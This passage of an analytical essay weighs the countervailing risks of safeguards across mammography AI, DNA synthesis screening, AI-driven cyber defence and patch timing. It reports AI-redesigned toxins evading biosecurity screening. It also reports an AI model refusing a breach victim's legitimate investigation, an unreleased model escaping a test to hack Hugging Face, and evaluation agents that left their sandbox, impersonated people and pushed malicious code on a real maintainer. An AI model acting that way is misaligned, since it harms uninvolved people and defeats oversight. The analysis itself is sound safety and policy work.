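An organisation can also respond to a safeguard by checking less, cutting staff or accepting more dangerous work. The MASAI mammography trial is a clear example of less checking, because its AI group required 44% less reading by radiologists, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Jessie Gommers, lead author of the trial's interval-cancer analysis, told AJMC that the results might justify using AI to relieve radiologists, who could then do other work and perhaps shorten waiting times.

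This is a reasonable way to use part of the benefit, because the trial measured missed cancers with the reduced checking already in place. A hospital that cut checking further, for instance by making radiologists read twice as fast, could not rely on this result. The trial also did not test AI with two radiologists for every mammogram, which might have caught more cancers and is the relevant comparison for a programme that can afford it.

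There is little evidence that organisations go further and cut staff or accept more dangerous cases because they have AI. None of the clinical studies above documents a hospital that did either. The rise in colonoscopies in Poland is not a clear example, because the suspension of the screening programme explains most of it.

Outside medicine, Uber may have relied on automation to replace a human check before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Some months earlier, it had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and the remaining operator was looking at a phone before the crash. Uber said, however, that the second person's job had been to record data. Hospitals could more easily investigate whether they are relying on AI in this way by comparing staffing levels and cases per shift before and after they introduce it.

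## Substitution effects in biosecurity screening

Besides taking less care, people can respond to a safety measure by switching to an alternative, the substitution effect described earlier. For example, in 2020 the European Union (EU) restricted bisphenol A in till receipts because it can harm reproduction. Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, a similar chemical that EU regulators later classified as harmful to reproduction too. Whether such a restriction helps depends on how many firms switch and how harmful the substitute is. If 80% of receipts switched to a substitute half as harmful and the rest became harmless, 40% of the original harm would remain. At that rate of switching, the restriction would backfire only if the substitute were more than 1.25 times as harmful as the original. Regulators can study likely substitutes in advance, and a US court overturned most of an asbestos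 ban in 1991 partly because the regulator had not properly studied them.

Substitution is harder to predict when suppliers screen DNA orders, because the buyers they most want to stop are looking for a way around the checks and won't answer surveys.

### How suppliers screen orders

A laboratory that needs a particular stretch of DNA usually sends the sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA. Since the same service could provide parts of a virus or the gene for a toxin, many suppliers check the order and the customer.

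Software compares each DNA order with a large database of known sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that the software flags an order if the closest match is a "sequence of concern", usually one from a dangerous organism. Staff check the customer by looking at institutional affiliations, publications and sanctions lists. Screening needs both checks because a vaccine laboratory and an attacker might order the same DNA.

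AI protein design weakens the first check. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Different chains can fold into similar shapes, and AI tools can now propose such chains. A redesigned toxin might therefore still work but be missed by software that searches for similar sequences.

### The Science study

In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used freely available AI tools to redesign ricin, a plant toxin. Horvitz says in a Microsoft Research podcast that thousands of the designs got past the screening software of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Jacob Beal, whose team makes another screening tool, told The Tech (2025) that the tool caught almost none of 10,000 altered versions of a toxin.

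Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in Science in 2025. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. Developers then updated the tools, and according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team spent ten months on the problem and distributed the fix to suppliers worldwide. The updated tools still missed about 3% of variants. Wittmann and colleagues claim the large improvement in detection for the designs more likely to keep working, so the 3% may not apply to all 76,000.

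The designs that screening missed may not be working toxins, because the team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the US think tank IFP, cites later laboratory tests in which a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way, did not reliably keep their function. The misses are also not a new risk created by screening, since a supplier that did not screen would have shipped the same orders.

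The 3% will also go out of date. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up by the same group, tested the four updated tools on shorter pieces of DNA. Two performed well without changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. But the original study used design tools from around 2023. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (November 2026), Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian warned that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further updates. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, so the warning comes from supporters of screening.

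### Suppliers that do not screen

Buyers have plenty of opportunity to avoid screening by changing suppliers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers publicly show that they screen. The Sentinel Bio staff who wrote the IFP strategy had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

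There is no comparable evidence that attackers switch suppliers. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so the claim that stricter screening would send attackers elsewhere remains a reasonable conjecture. The best documented switch was toward screening. At least one German supplier adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants, which then required buying from suppliers that screen.

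How much the gaps matter depends on whether an attacker can find them. Suppose a share *c* of suppliers screen, their screening catches a share *k* of dangerous orders, and the buyer chooses a supplier at random. The order succeeds with probability 1 − *ck*. If it fails, the buyer tries again with probability *r*, and otherwise gives up or is arrested. The chance *S* of eventually getting the DNA is therefore:

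*S* = (1 − *ck*) + *ckrS*, which gives *S* = (1 − *ck*)/(1 − *rck*)

The table assumes that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders.

| Suppliers that screen | Buyer succeeds, if half of those blocked try again | Buyer succeeds, if 90% try again |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |

IFP describes a fuller model with the same kind of steps. It concludes that screening achieves little until 50 to 60% of suppliers do it, and proposes a target of more than 80%. The right-hand column shows how much that target relies on blocked buyers giving up or being caught. If suppliers refuse orders but nobody investigates the buyers, a persistent buyer will usually succeed even when 80% of suppliers screen orders.

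A buyer who can tell which suppliers don't screen will succeed at any coverage below 100%. IFP therefore wants attackers to be unsure which suppliers screen, and compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because a professional thief steals many cars and will sooner or later take one with a transmitter, while someone planning a biological attack may need only one successful purchase. It also fits poorly with IFP's own model, in which low coverage achieves almost nothing.

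### Benchtop machines

A buyer could also avoid suppliers by using a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Laboratories use these machines, but there is no documented case of an attacker buying one to escape screening. IFP says few are in use today but expects them to become more common and to make longer sequences.

Manufacturers could build screening into benchtop DNA synthesizers. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that modern cryptography makes secure screening possible even on machines that never connect to the internet. The obstacle is partly a lack of people, since Monrad and colleagues could find nobody working full-time on securing these machines. Such controls are much easier to add before thousands of machines have been sold.

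### What screening costs honest customers

Almost every order that screening flags comes from an honest customer. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, said in 2025 that "close to zero" people had tried to order malicious proteins. A year later, NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* described cases in which researchers had tried to use Anthropic's AI models for biological work with potentially harmful uses. These cases involved requests to AI models, not DNA orders, so they don't contradict Diggans, but they are a reason not to assume the number will stay near zero.

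Public data on false alarms is scarce. *Beyond sequence similarity* lists flagging harmless sequences from regulated organisms as a known weakness of current screening. IFP says the screening tool SecureDNA can check even very short sequences with few false alarms, but gives no rate. Diggans called it "an incredibly rare thing" for screening to flag an order for a concerning protein.

A hypothetical supplier handles 100,000 orders a year, wrongly flags 1% of them, and receives one malicious order every ten years. Its staff would clear 10,000 wrongly flagged orders for each malicious one. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at equal or better accuracy. If clearing each flag cost the same as one customer check, the supplier would spend about $140,000 per malicious order with human reviewers, or $12,000 with AI assistance.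 Both sums are tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic, but an expert assessment of the DNA itself could cost much more than a customer check.

Such savings might tempt suppliers or laboratories to drop human review altogether, though this is conjecture. The financial case for it is weak, because a supplier already paying $1.18 per customer can save at most that much by removing the remaining human work. A more plausible danger is that reviewers stay in place but stop paying attention. Someone who has cleared thousands of harmless orders, each with a reassuring AI summary, has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. This would be automation bias, and a supplier could test for it by slipping invented suspicious orders into the queue.

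Researchers may also abandon work that screening delays. In the invented case, holding each of the year's 1,000 flagged orders for two days would delay customers by 2,000 days in total, which probably matters more than the supplier's yearly review bill of about $14,000. Suppliers worry about losing customers whose orders they wrongly flag. But the evidence does not include a count of abandoned projects, and a two-day delay seems unlikely to end many. Longer delays could matter more during an outbreak, when researchers urgently need DNA from the organisms that screening flags.

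According to IFP, the British Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 in avoided pandemic losses for every £1 spent, with a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million. Research lost to delays would have to cost the UK £150 million a year, beyond anything already counted, to cancel the net benefit. The benefit estimate is the weak point because it depends on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how much of that risk British screening removes. If the benefits were less than about 29% of the estimate, the costs would exceed them.

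### When the screening tool becomes a hazard

A screening system contains knowledge about what is dangerous. If it leaked, an attacker might learn which sequences to want, or which orders the system fails to recognise. Researchers call this an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. (Attackers can use tools for defending computers in a similar way.)

The harm from a leak depends on what is leaked. An attacker would learn little from a list of known pathogens, because many of their genomes are already online. A detailed ranking of sequences by danger would reveal more. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary body of suppliers, scientists and policymakers, has already sorted over 1.1 million sequences. The most sensitive item would probably be an AI model that predicts whether an unfamiliar sequence has a harmful function, because a model good enough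 to recognise a new toxin might also help someone design one. Developers are building such models because they could catch threats that similarity searches miss. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that better screening will probably need the same AI technology that now threatens it.

No leak of this kind is on record, so the harm is hypothetical, but people in the field already take precautions against it. Wittmann and colleagues withheld some of their data and code from open publication. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive material and vets people who ask for it, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous parts. Other teams have left tests of suppliers unpublished to avoid revealing specific weaknesses.

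Secrecy also keeps small suppliers from fixing weaknesses they don't know about, and outsiders from checking claims about tools they aren't allowed to examine. Controlled access is a sensible compromise for the Science study, because the developers who needed the results received them before publication. It is less satisfactory for the unpublished supplier tests, because readers have to trust IFP's account of them. IFP relies on these tests to show that screening is inadequate, after critics disputed the methods of a published 2025 study.

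### Whether displacement makes screening pointless

Screening can prevent some people from obtaining dangerous DNA even if most of those it blocks try another route. Sceptics can argue that it only moves the problem, because a determined attacker will always find a way around it. Suppose there are 100 attempts, all of which would succeed without screening. Screening blocks 60. Of these, 45 switch to another supplier or a benchtop machine, and 15 of the 45 then fail because the buyer lacks the skill or money or gets caught. The other 30 that switch succeed. Screening therefore prevents 30 successes, half as many as it would if nobody switched.

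If screening blocks *B* attempts, a share *d* of the people behind them switch to another route, and a share *s* of those who switch succeed, then screening prevents *B*(1 − *ds*) successes.

| Blocked attempts that switch | Switched attempts that succeed | Successes prevented, out of 60 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 |
| 75% | 67% | 30 |
| 90% | 90% | 11 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Screening is pointless only in the bottom row, where everyone switches and every switch works. It would increase harm only if it pushed people towards something more dangerous, as when a substitute chemical is more toxic than the original. In the second row, 30 successes by people who switched replace 60 direct ones, so screening would increase harm only if each of the 30 were more than twice as harmful as a direct one. That could happen if attackers with their own machines were much harder for the police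 to notice.

A better objection is that screening mainly stops the buyers who are least likely to build a weapon. Suppose ten of the 100 buyers are experts, each with a 30% chance of turning the DNA into a working weapon, and 90 are novices with a 1% chance. Without screening, the expected number of weapons is 3.9. If every blocked expert finds another route, all 30 prevented purchases are by novices, and the 30% drop in purchases reduces the expected number of weapons by only about 8%, to 3.6.

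AI could change this calculation by making novices more capable. If it raised their chance of success from 1% to 10%, screening would reduce the expected number of weapons from 12 to nine, or by 25%. We don't yet know whether AI does this. In a trial that Sentinel Bio co-funded, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. AI models from mid-2025 gave them no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, although those with access to AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved a great deal since, so the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with current ones. Screening may therefore be least useful against the people who are most dangerous today and more useful against novices whom AI might make dangerous.

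### Screening rules in late 2026

The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen all but the shortest sequences with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test suppliers, which previously only had to declare that they screened. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred for up to five years from applying for more. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

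Requiring federal grant holders to buy from suppliers that screen still lets privately funded buyers use firms that don't. An attacker is unlikely to be spending a federal grant, so the policy will probably constrain one only if suppliers decide to screen everybody, which those with both kinds of customer may well do for convenience. Certification could even make firms that don't screen easier to find. Grant holders have to know which suppliers qualify, and IFP warns that a public list of them would show attackers which firms to avoid. The list would be an imperfect guide, because a firm missing from it might still screen.

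Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, are more optimistic about the reach of US rules. They estimate that a domestic requirement could reduce risk from roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would comply to keep American customers. That estimate would be too high for the present policy, which doesn't bind the pharmaceutical companies that place many of the orders. It also measures the share of orders rather than suppliers, and an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Two bills in Congress could lead to rules for the whole US market, but neither had become law by mid-November.

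The policy does more about benchtop machines, requiring new ones to run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised. But machines already in laboratories are exempt, which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects to in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of Science's reporting. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't oblige them to. Drew Endy of Stanford University adds that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

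The EU's proposed Biotech Act would go further by requiring every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, whoever the customer is, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. It is not yet in force, and Mehta and Hopkins expect its adoption in 2027. The UK has had detailed but voluntary guidance since 2024, and IFP says the government has named mandatory screening as a priority.

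Even if all three made screening compulsory, buyers could order elsewhere. By IFP's count, a third of the suppliers that make gene-length DNA are in China, which has no national screening rules, although large Chinese firms such as BGI screen voluntarily. Gronvall points out that people can also modify organisms without ordering new DNA. She supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which reduce the harm of a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one, whichever route the attacker takes.

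## Cyber defence with tools that attackers can also use

Unlike DNA screening software, which mostly helps people trying to prevent an attack, software that finds security flaws in other programs helps both defenders and attackers, because both start by looking for flaws. An ability that helps both sides is called a dual-use capability. If a program's maker finds a flaw first, it can write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. If an attacker finds it first, they can write an exploit, which uses the flaw to steal data or take over a computer.

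### The race to find a flaw

Suppose defenders find a given flaw at an average rate of *a* per month and attackers at *b* per month, both at random. Defenders are first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). They then need *L* months to write a patch and get users to install it, and the chance that attackers don't find the flaw in that time is *e*^(−*bL*). The probability *P* that defenders close the flaw before attackers know about it is therefore:

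*P* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) × *e*^(−*bL*)

If both sides get a tool that makes them *k* times faster, *k* cancels out of the first factor, but the second falls to *e*^(−*kbL*). The tool therefore favours attackers unless patching speeds up too.

The table assumes that *a* is 0.03, *b* is 0.01, and the tool makes its users ten times faster.

| Who has the tool | Time to patch | Flaws closed before attackers find them |
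|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months | 73% |
| Defenders only | 3 months | 94% |
| Both sides | 3 months | 56% |
| Both sides | 9 days | 73% |
| Attackers only | 3 months | 17% |

The model covers who wins each race but not when. When both sides have the tool, the races finish in about a tenth of the time, so most of the attackers' wins come in the first months. After that, few old flaws remain, and software becomes safer as long as programmers don't add new flaws as quickly as old ones are fixed.

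### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. To give defenders a head start, it did not release the model to the public and limited access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

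The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

A progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Far fewer of the flaws in those projects had been patched.

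| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked to receive them straight away. About 62% of the checked flaws were real and serious, so the full list probably contained nearly 3,900 such flaws. Maintainers had patched about 2% of them. Anthropic expected more patches soon, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but it reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

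The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of the reduction in risk. A flaw that a defender has found remains just as dangerous until someone writes a patch and users install it. A list of unpatched flaws is also an information hazard, like the most sensitive parts of a DNA screening system.

### How much the model added

The number of flaws found also doesn't show what defenders would have found without Mythos Preview. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding flaws from exploiting them. On a combined index of about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which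 tests AI models, also found a large improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

The improvement in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws disclosed was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But defenders were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Nobody has published a comparison with the best alternative, which is an equally large search with an older model.

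The results for curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, suggest the gain may sometimes be small. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, so 80% of its reports were wrong, compared with about 9% in Anthropic's checked sample of open-source flaws. Much of the difference may be because auditors had already removed most of curl's flaws, leaving few real ones to find. The curl maintainers thought the number of false alarms was low.

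If Epoch AI is right, the model's clearest advance was in writing exploits, the skill attackers need most because they can't use a flaw without an exploit. Defenders benefit too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking a false alarm. But defenders can patch a flaw without one. This is a good argument for having restricted the model at first.

### How long the head start lasted

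On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

Restricted access lasted 63 days. A serious flaw took about two weeks to patch on average, and finders usually give users another 45 days to install the patch before publishing the details. That adds up to about 59 days, so the head start was only just long enough for flaws that Anthropic reported in the first few days. The safeguards may have extended the head start by making Fable 5 less useful to attackers.

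Competitors may have shortened it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside tests had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber just as powerful. Epoch AI thinks some comparisons understated Mythos Preview's lead over the standard GPT-5.5, because they used an early version of Anthropic's model or tests too easy to show the difference. Even so, GPT-5.5 was also about three months ahead of the trend.

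### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

For several months, defenders' use of AI was easier to see than attackers'. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. The pattern was similar in early November, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual report. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had received more than 1,000 security patches in a month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

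On 24 November the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software designed for authorised security tests, in which a company pays people to attack its systems. They ran it on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on other models through illegally resold access. The software works faster and searches more thoroughly than a person.

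This is evidence of dual-use harm, because attackers are using tools built for defence, but it isn't evidence that Mythos Preview or Project Glasswing caused the rise. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, that attackers could already have obtained every capability the tools gave them, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. A typical weakness was a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

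The NCSC's statement also doesn't show how many attacks AI added. Suppose a country used to suffer 100 attacks a month, none of them using AI, and now suffers 120, of which 60 use AI. AI-assisted attacks have risen by 60, but total attacks by only 20, because many attackers have changed their methods. The NCSC adds that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, so defenders may also be noticing a larger share of the attacks that use them than of other attacks.

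Attackers may soon have better tools. On 1 December the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### Who should have access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that the strongest models should be widely available. He observes that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so he expects AI to help them less than it helps defenders. Companies keep closed models on their own computers, where they can monitor use and block people who misuse them. Open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and attackers can remove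 an open model's safety training. Saxe concludes that restricting closed models mainly takes tools away from defenders.

In May, Anthropic argued for restriction on the grounds that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Releasing one without them would make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Restricting access would give the makers of the most important software time to fix its flaws first, which would also protect their customers.

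The attacks reported in November support part of Saxe's argument, since many of the attackers used open models that no restriction on Mythos Preview could have affected. But some used illegally resold access to models that companies control, so monitoring had not kept all attackers out. Saxe's point about skilled attackers also leaves out unskilled ones, who may gain the most from AI, as novices might in biology.

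His point about numbers is weaker than it looks, because defenders are short of people to write and install patches. A thousand more people searching for flaws would not help a volunteer who already has too many reports. Organisations also have to agree on what an automated defence may shut down. *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), by Dave Chismon of NCSC, quotes the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political.

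The two sides disagree less about a short restriction than about a long one. If open models catch up within six months, a restriction gives defenders at most about six months to patch flaws, and its value depends on how many they patch. Anthropic expected other companies to develop similar models soon. A restriction could also have a substitution effect if attackers turned from the partners' software to programs that nobody had scanned. That would transfer risk to the users of those programs, but no one has shown that it happened.

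### When safeguards block defenders

A safeguard against misuse can mistake a defender for an attacker. David Bianco of Talos, Cisco's security research arm, calls the resulting delay a "safety penalty". The main example in Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026) is a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual AI model to help investigate, but the model refused, and switching to an open model delayed the company's response.

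The example is persuasive because few people have a more legitimate reason to ask for help than a victim investigating a break-in. But Bianco gives no figure for how often models refuse defenders. His claim that attackers face no such penalty is also too strong, because open models may be weaker, though he thinks they have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Cisco sells security products and was one of Glasswing's first partners, so it has a commercial interest in how much access defenders get.

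A fair assessment of a model's safeguards would need to estimate how many requests they block from attackers and defenders, how often blocked attackers get the same help elsewhere, and how serious the consequences are. Suppose a model receives 10,000 security requests, 100 from attackers and the rest from defenders, and its safeguards block 95% of the attackers' requests and 2% of the defenders'. They block 95 requests from attackers and 198 from defenders, or about two from defenders for each one from an attacker. If attackers get the same help from an open model for 80% of their blocked requests, the safeguards deny them help on only 19, and block about ten defenders' requests for each of those. That could still be worthwhile if most refusals delay an analyst by a few minutes and some of the 19 requests would have led to serious attacks.

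Checking who is asking could reduce both errors. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who face fewer blocks once vetted. This resembles the customer checks in DNA screening. It would be a risk-superior option if the checks kept attackers out, though an organisation that hasn't applied before an emergency may still be blocked during one. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to have another model ready.

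### When to install a patch

A faulty security patch can break the system it is meant to protect. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) weighs this risk against the risk of a break-in if the patch is delayed. The chance that a new patch will cause a failure falls over time as other users install it and report problems, while the chance of a break-in rises as attackers learn about the flaw and share tools for exploiting it.

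Let *p*~fail~(*t*) be the chance that a patch installed on day *t* causes a failure, and *p*~breach~(*t*) the chance of a break-in if the system remains unpatched. In their model, an administrator should install the patch on the first day when:

*p*~fail~(*t*) × cost of a failure + cost of installing ≤ *p*~breach~(*t*) × cost of a break-in

If installing costs almost nothing and a break-in costs *C* times as much as a failure, this condition becomes *p*~fail~(*t*) ≤ *C* × *p*~breach~(*t*). The curves for the two expected costs cross on that day.

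If *p*~breach~(*t*) means the chance of a break-in by day *t*, the total risk is lowest when waiting one more day would add as much attack risk as it removes in patch risk. That may happen before or after the curves cross, so Beattie and colleagues' statement that the total is lowest at the crossing point isn't generally true.

Suppose a faulty patch would cost a company $100,000 and a break-in $200,000. A new patch has a 5% chance of causing a failure, and this chance halves every five days. The table compares attackers who have a 0.1% chance of breaking in each day with attackers whom AI has made ten times faster.

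| Days before patching | Expected loss from a faulty patch | Total with slow attackers | Total with fast attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $3,800 | $4,200 | $7,800 |
| 5 | $2,500 | $3,500 | $12,500 |
| 9 | $1,400 | $3,200 | $19,400 |
| 14 | $700 | $3,500 | $28,700 |

With slow attackers, the best time to patch is day nine and the curves cross on day eight, so either rule works. With fast attackers, the company should patch immediately, because waiting until the curves cross, on about day two, would raise the expected loss by more than half.

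AI may also make installing patches riskier. Large software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. If each fix had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of breaking something, an update with 20 fixes would cause trouble about 2% of the time, and one with 300 about 26% of the time. Programmers in a hurry may also test less, but AI could help them test more thoroughly, so its overall effect on this risk is uncertain. In the example with fast attackers, a new patch's chance of failure would have to exceed about 14% before any delay made sense.

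The NCSC's December advice to patch within hours makes sense when attackers move fast. But waiting makes a patch less likely to fail only because others install it first and find its faults. If everyone patches within hours, nobody learns from anyone else, and a faulty update can disable many organisations at once, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Installing a patch on a few less important machines first would preserve some of that learning but cause a short delay.

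The NCSC also advised organisations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet. This lowers the chance of a break-in without requiring anyone to patch in haste, so it can reduce both risks. Anthropic similarly recommends basic measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, because they help even when a patch arrives late.

A single total can still hide differences between the harms. A break-in may expose private records, while a failed patch usually makes a system unavailable. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams built a later model of patch timing around this trade-off between confidentiality and availability. A hospital whose patients depend on its computers every minute might reasonably wait longer to patch than a law firm whose main concern is secrecy.

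### The outages of November 2026

A run of outages in November 2026 led people to ask whether AI was responsible. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the stated causes.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | In part, a failure during a server upgrade, traced to a hidden defect in a network fix |
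| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, which an official linked to security patches |

The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI, including AI agents, did not cause its outage. In a separate incident, a cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system.

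The NSA outage is the only one with a stated link to flaws that AI helped find. In October, AI helped detect widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that patching after this alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". His account is compatible with that of the NSA, which described routine maintenance but didn't mention PHP.

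On this evidence, the NSA outage is an example of a countervailing risk of using AI to find flaws. Judging whether the agency patched too quickly would require an estimate of how likely an attack would have been if it had waited, and none is public. The grounding of flights for more than four hours did far more visible damage, but there is no basis for attributing it to AI or to patching. It is unclear whether Microsoft's faulty network fix is another case, because the company has not said what the fix was for.

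### When a safety test creates risk

Testing whether a model is dangerous can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a simulated cyberattack to solve. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off, to measure the models' full capabilities.

In ten runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

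The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up some runs incorrectly, so the agent believed the task had no legitimate solution. But some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

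It is also unclear whether the agents understood that their targets were real. AISI first described the evidence as mixed. Its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. A mistaken belief that everything was simulated therefore can't fully explain the behaviour.

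The test targeted the risk that a dangerous model would reach the public before anyone knew what it could do. It created a countervailing risk for software maintainers and users who had no part in the test. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The judgment had become outdated, as had NHTSA's early figures on airbag deaths.

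Stopping such tests would remove this risk but leave regulators and developers knowing less about the models. It is more useful to compare the tests as they were run with the same tests under tighter controls. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which doesn't require access to the whole internet. It already restricted connections in its other evaluations, and is now adding similar restrictions to its cyber tests, along with monitoring that can block an agent during a run. In July, general security monitoring took about three days to detect the activity, which staff then contained within an hour. The new controls would probably make the tests slightly less realistic but much less risky to outsiders.

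## Rare, large and correlated failures

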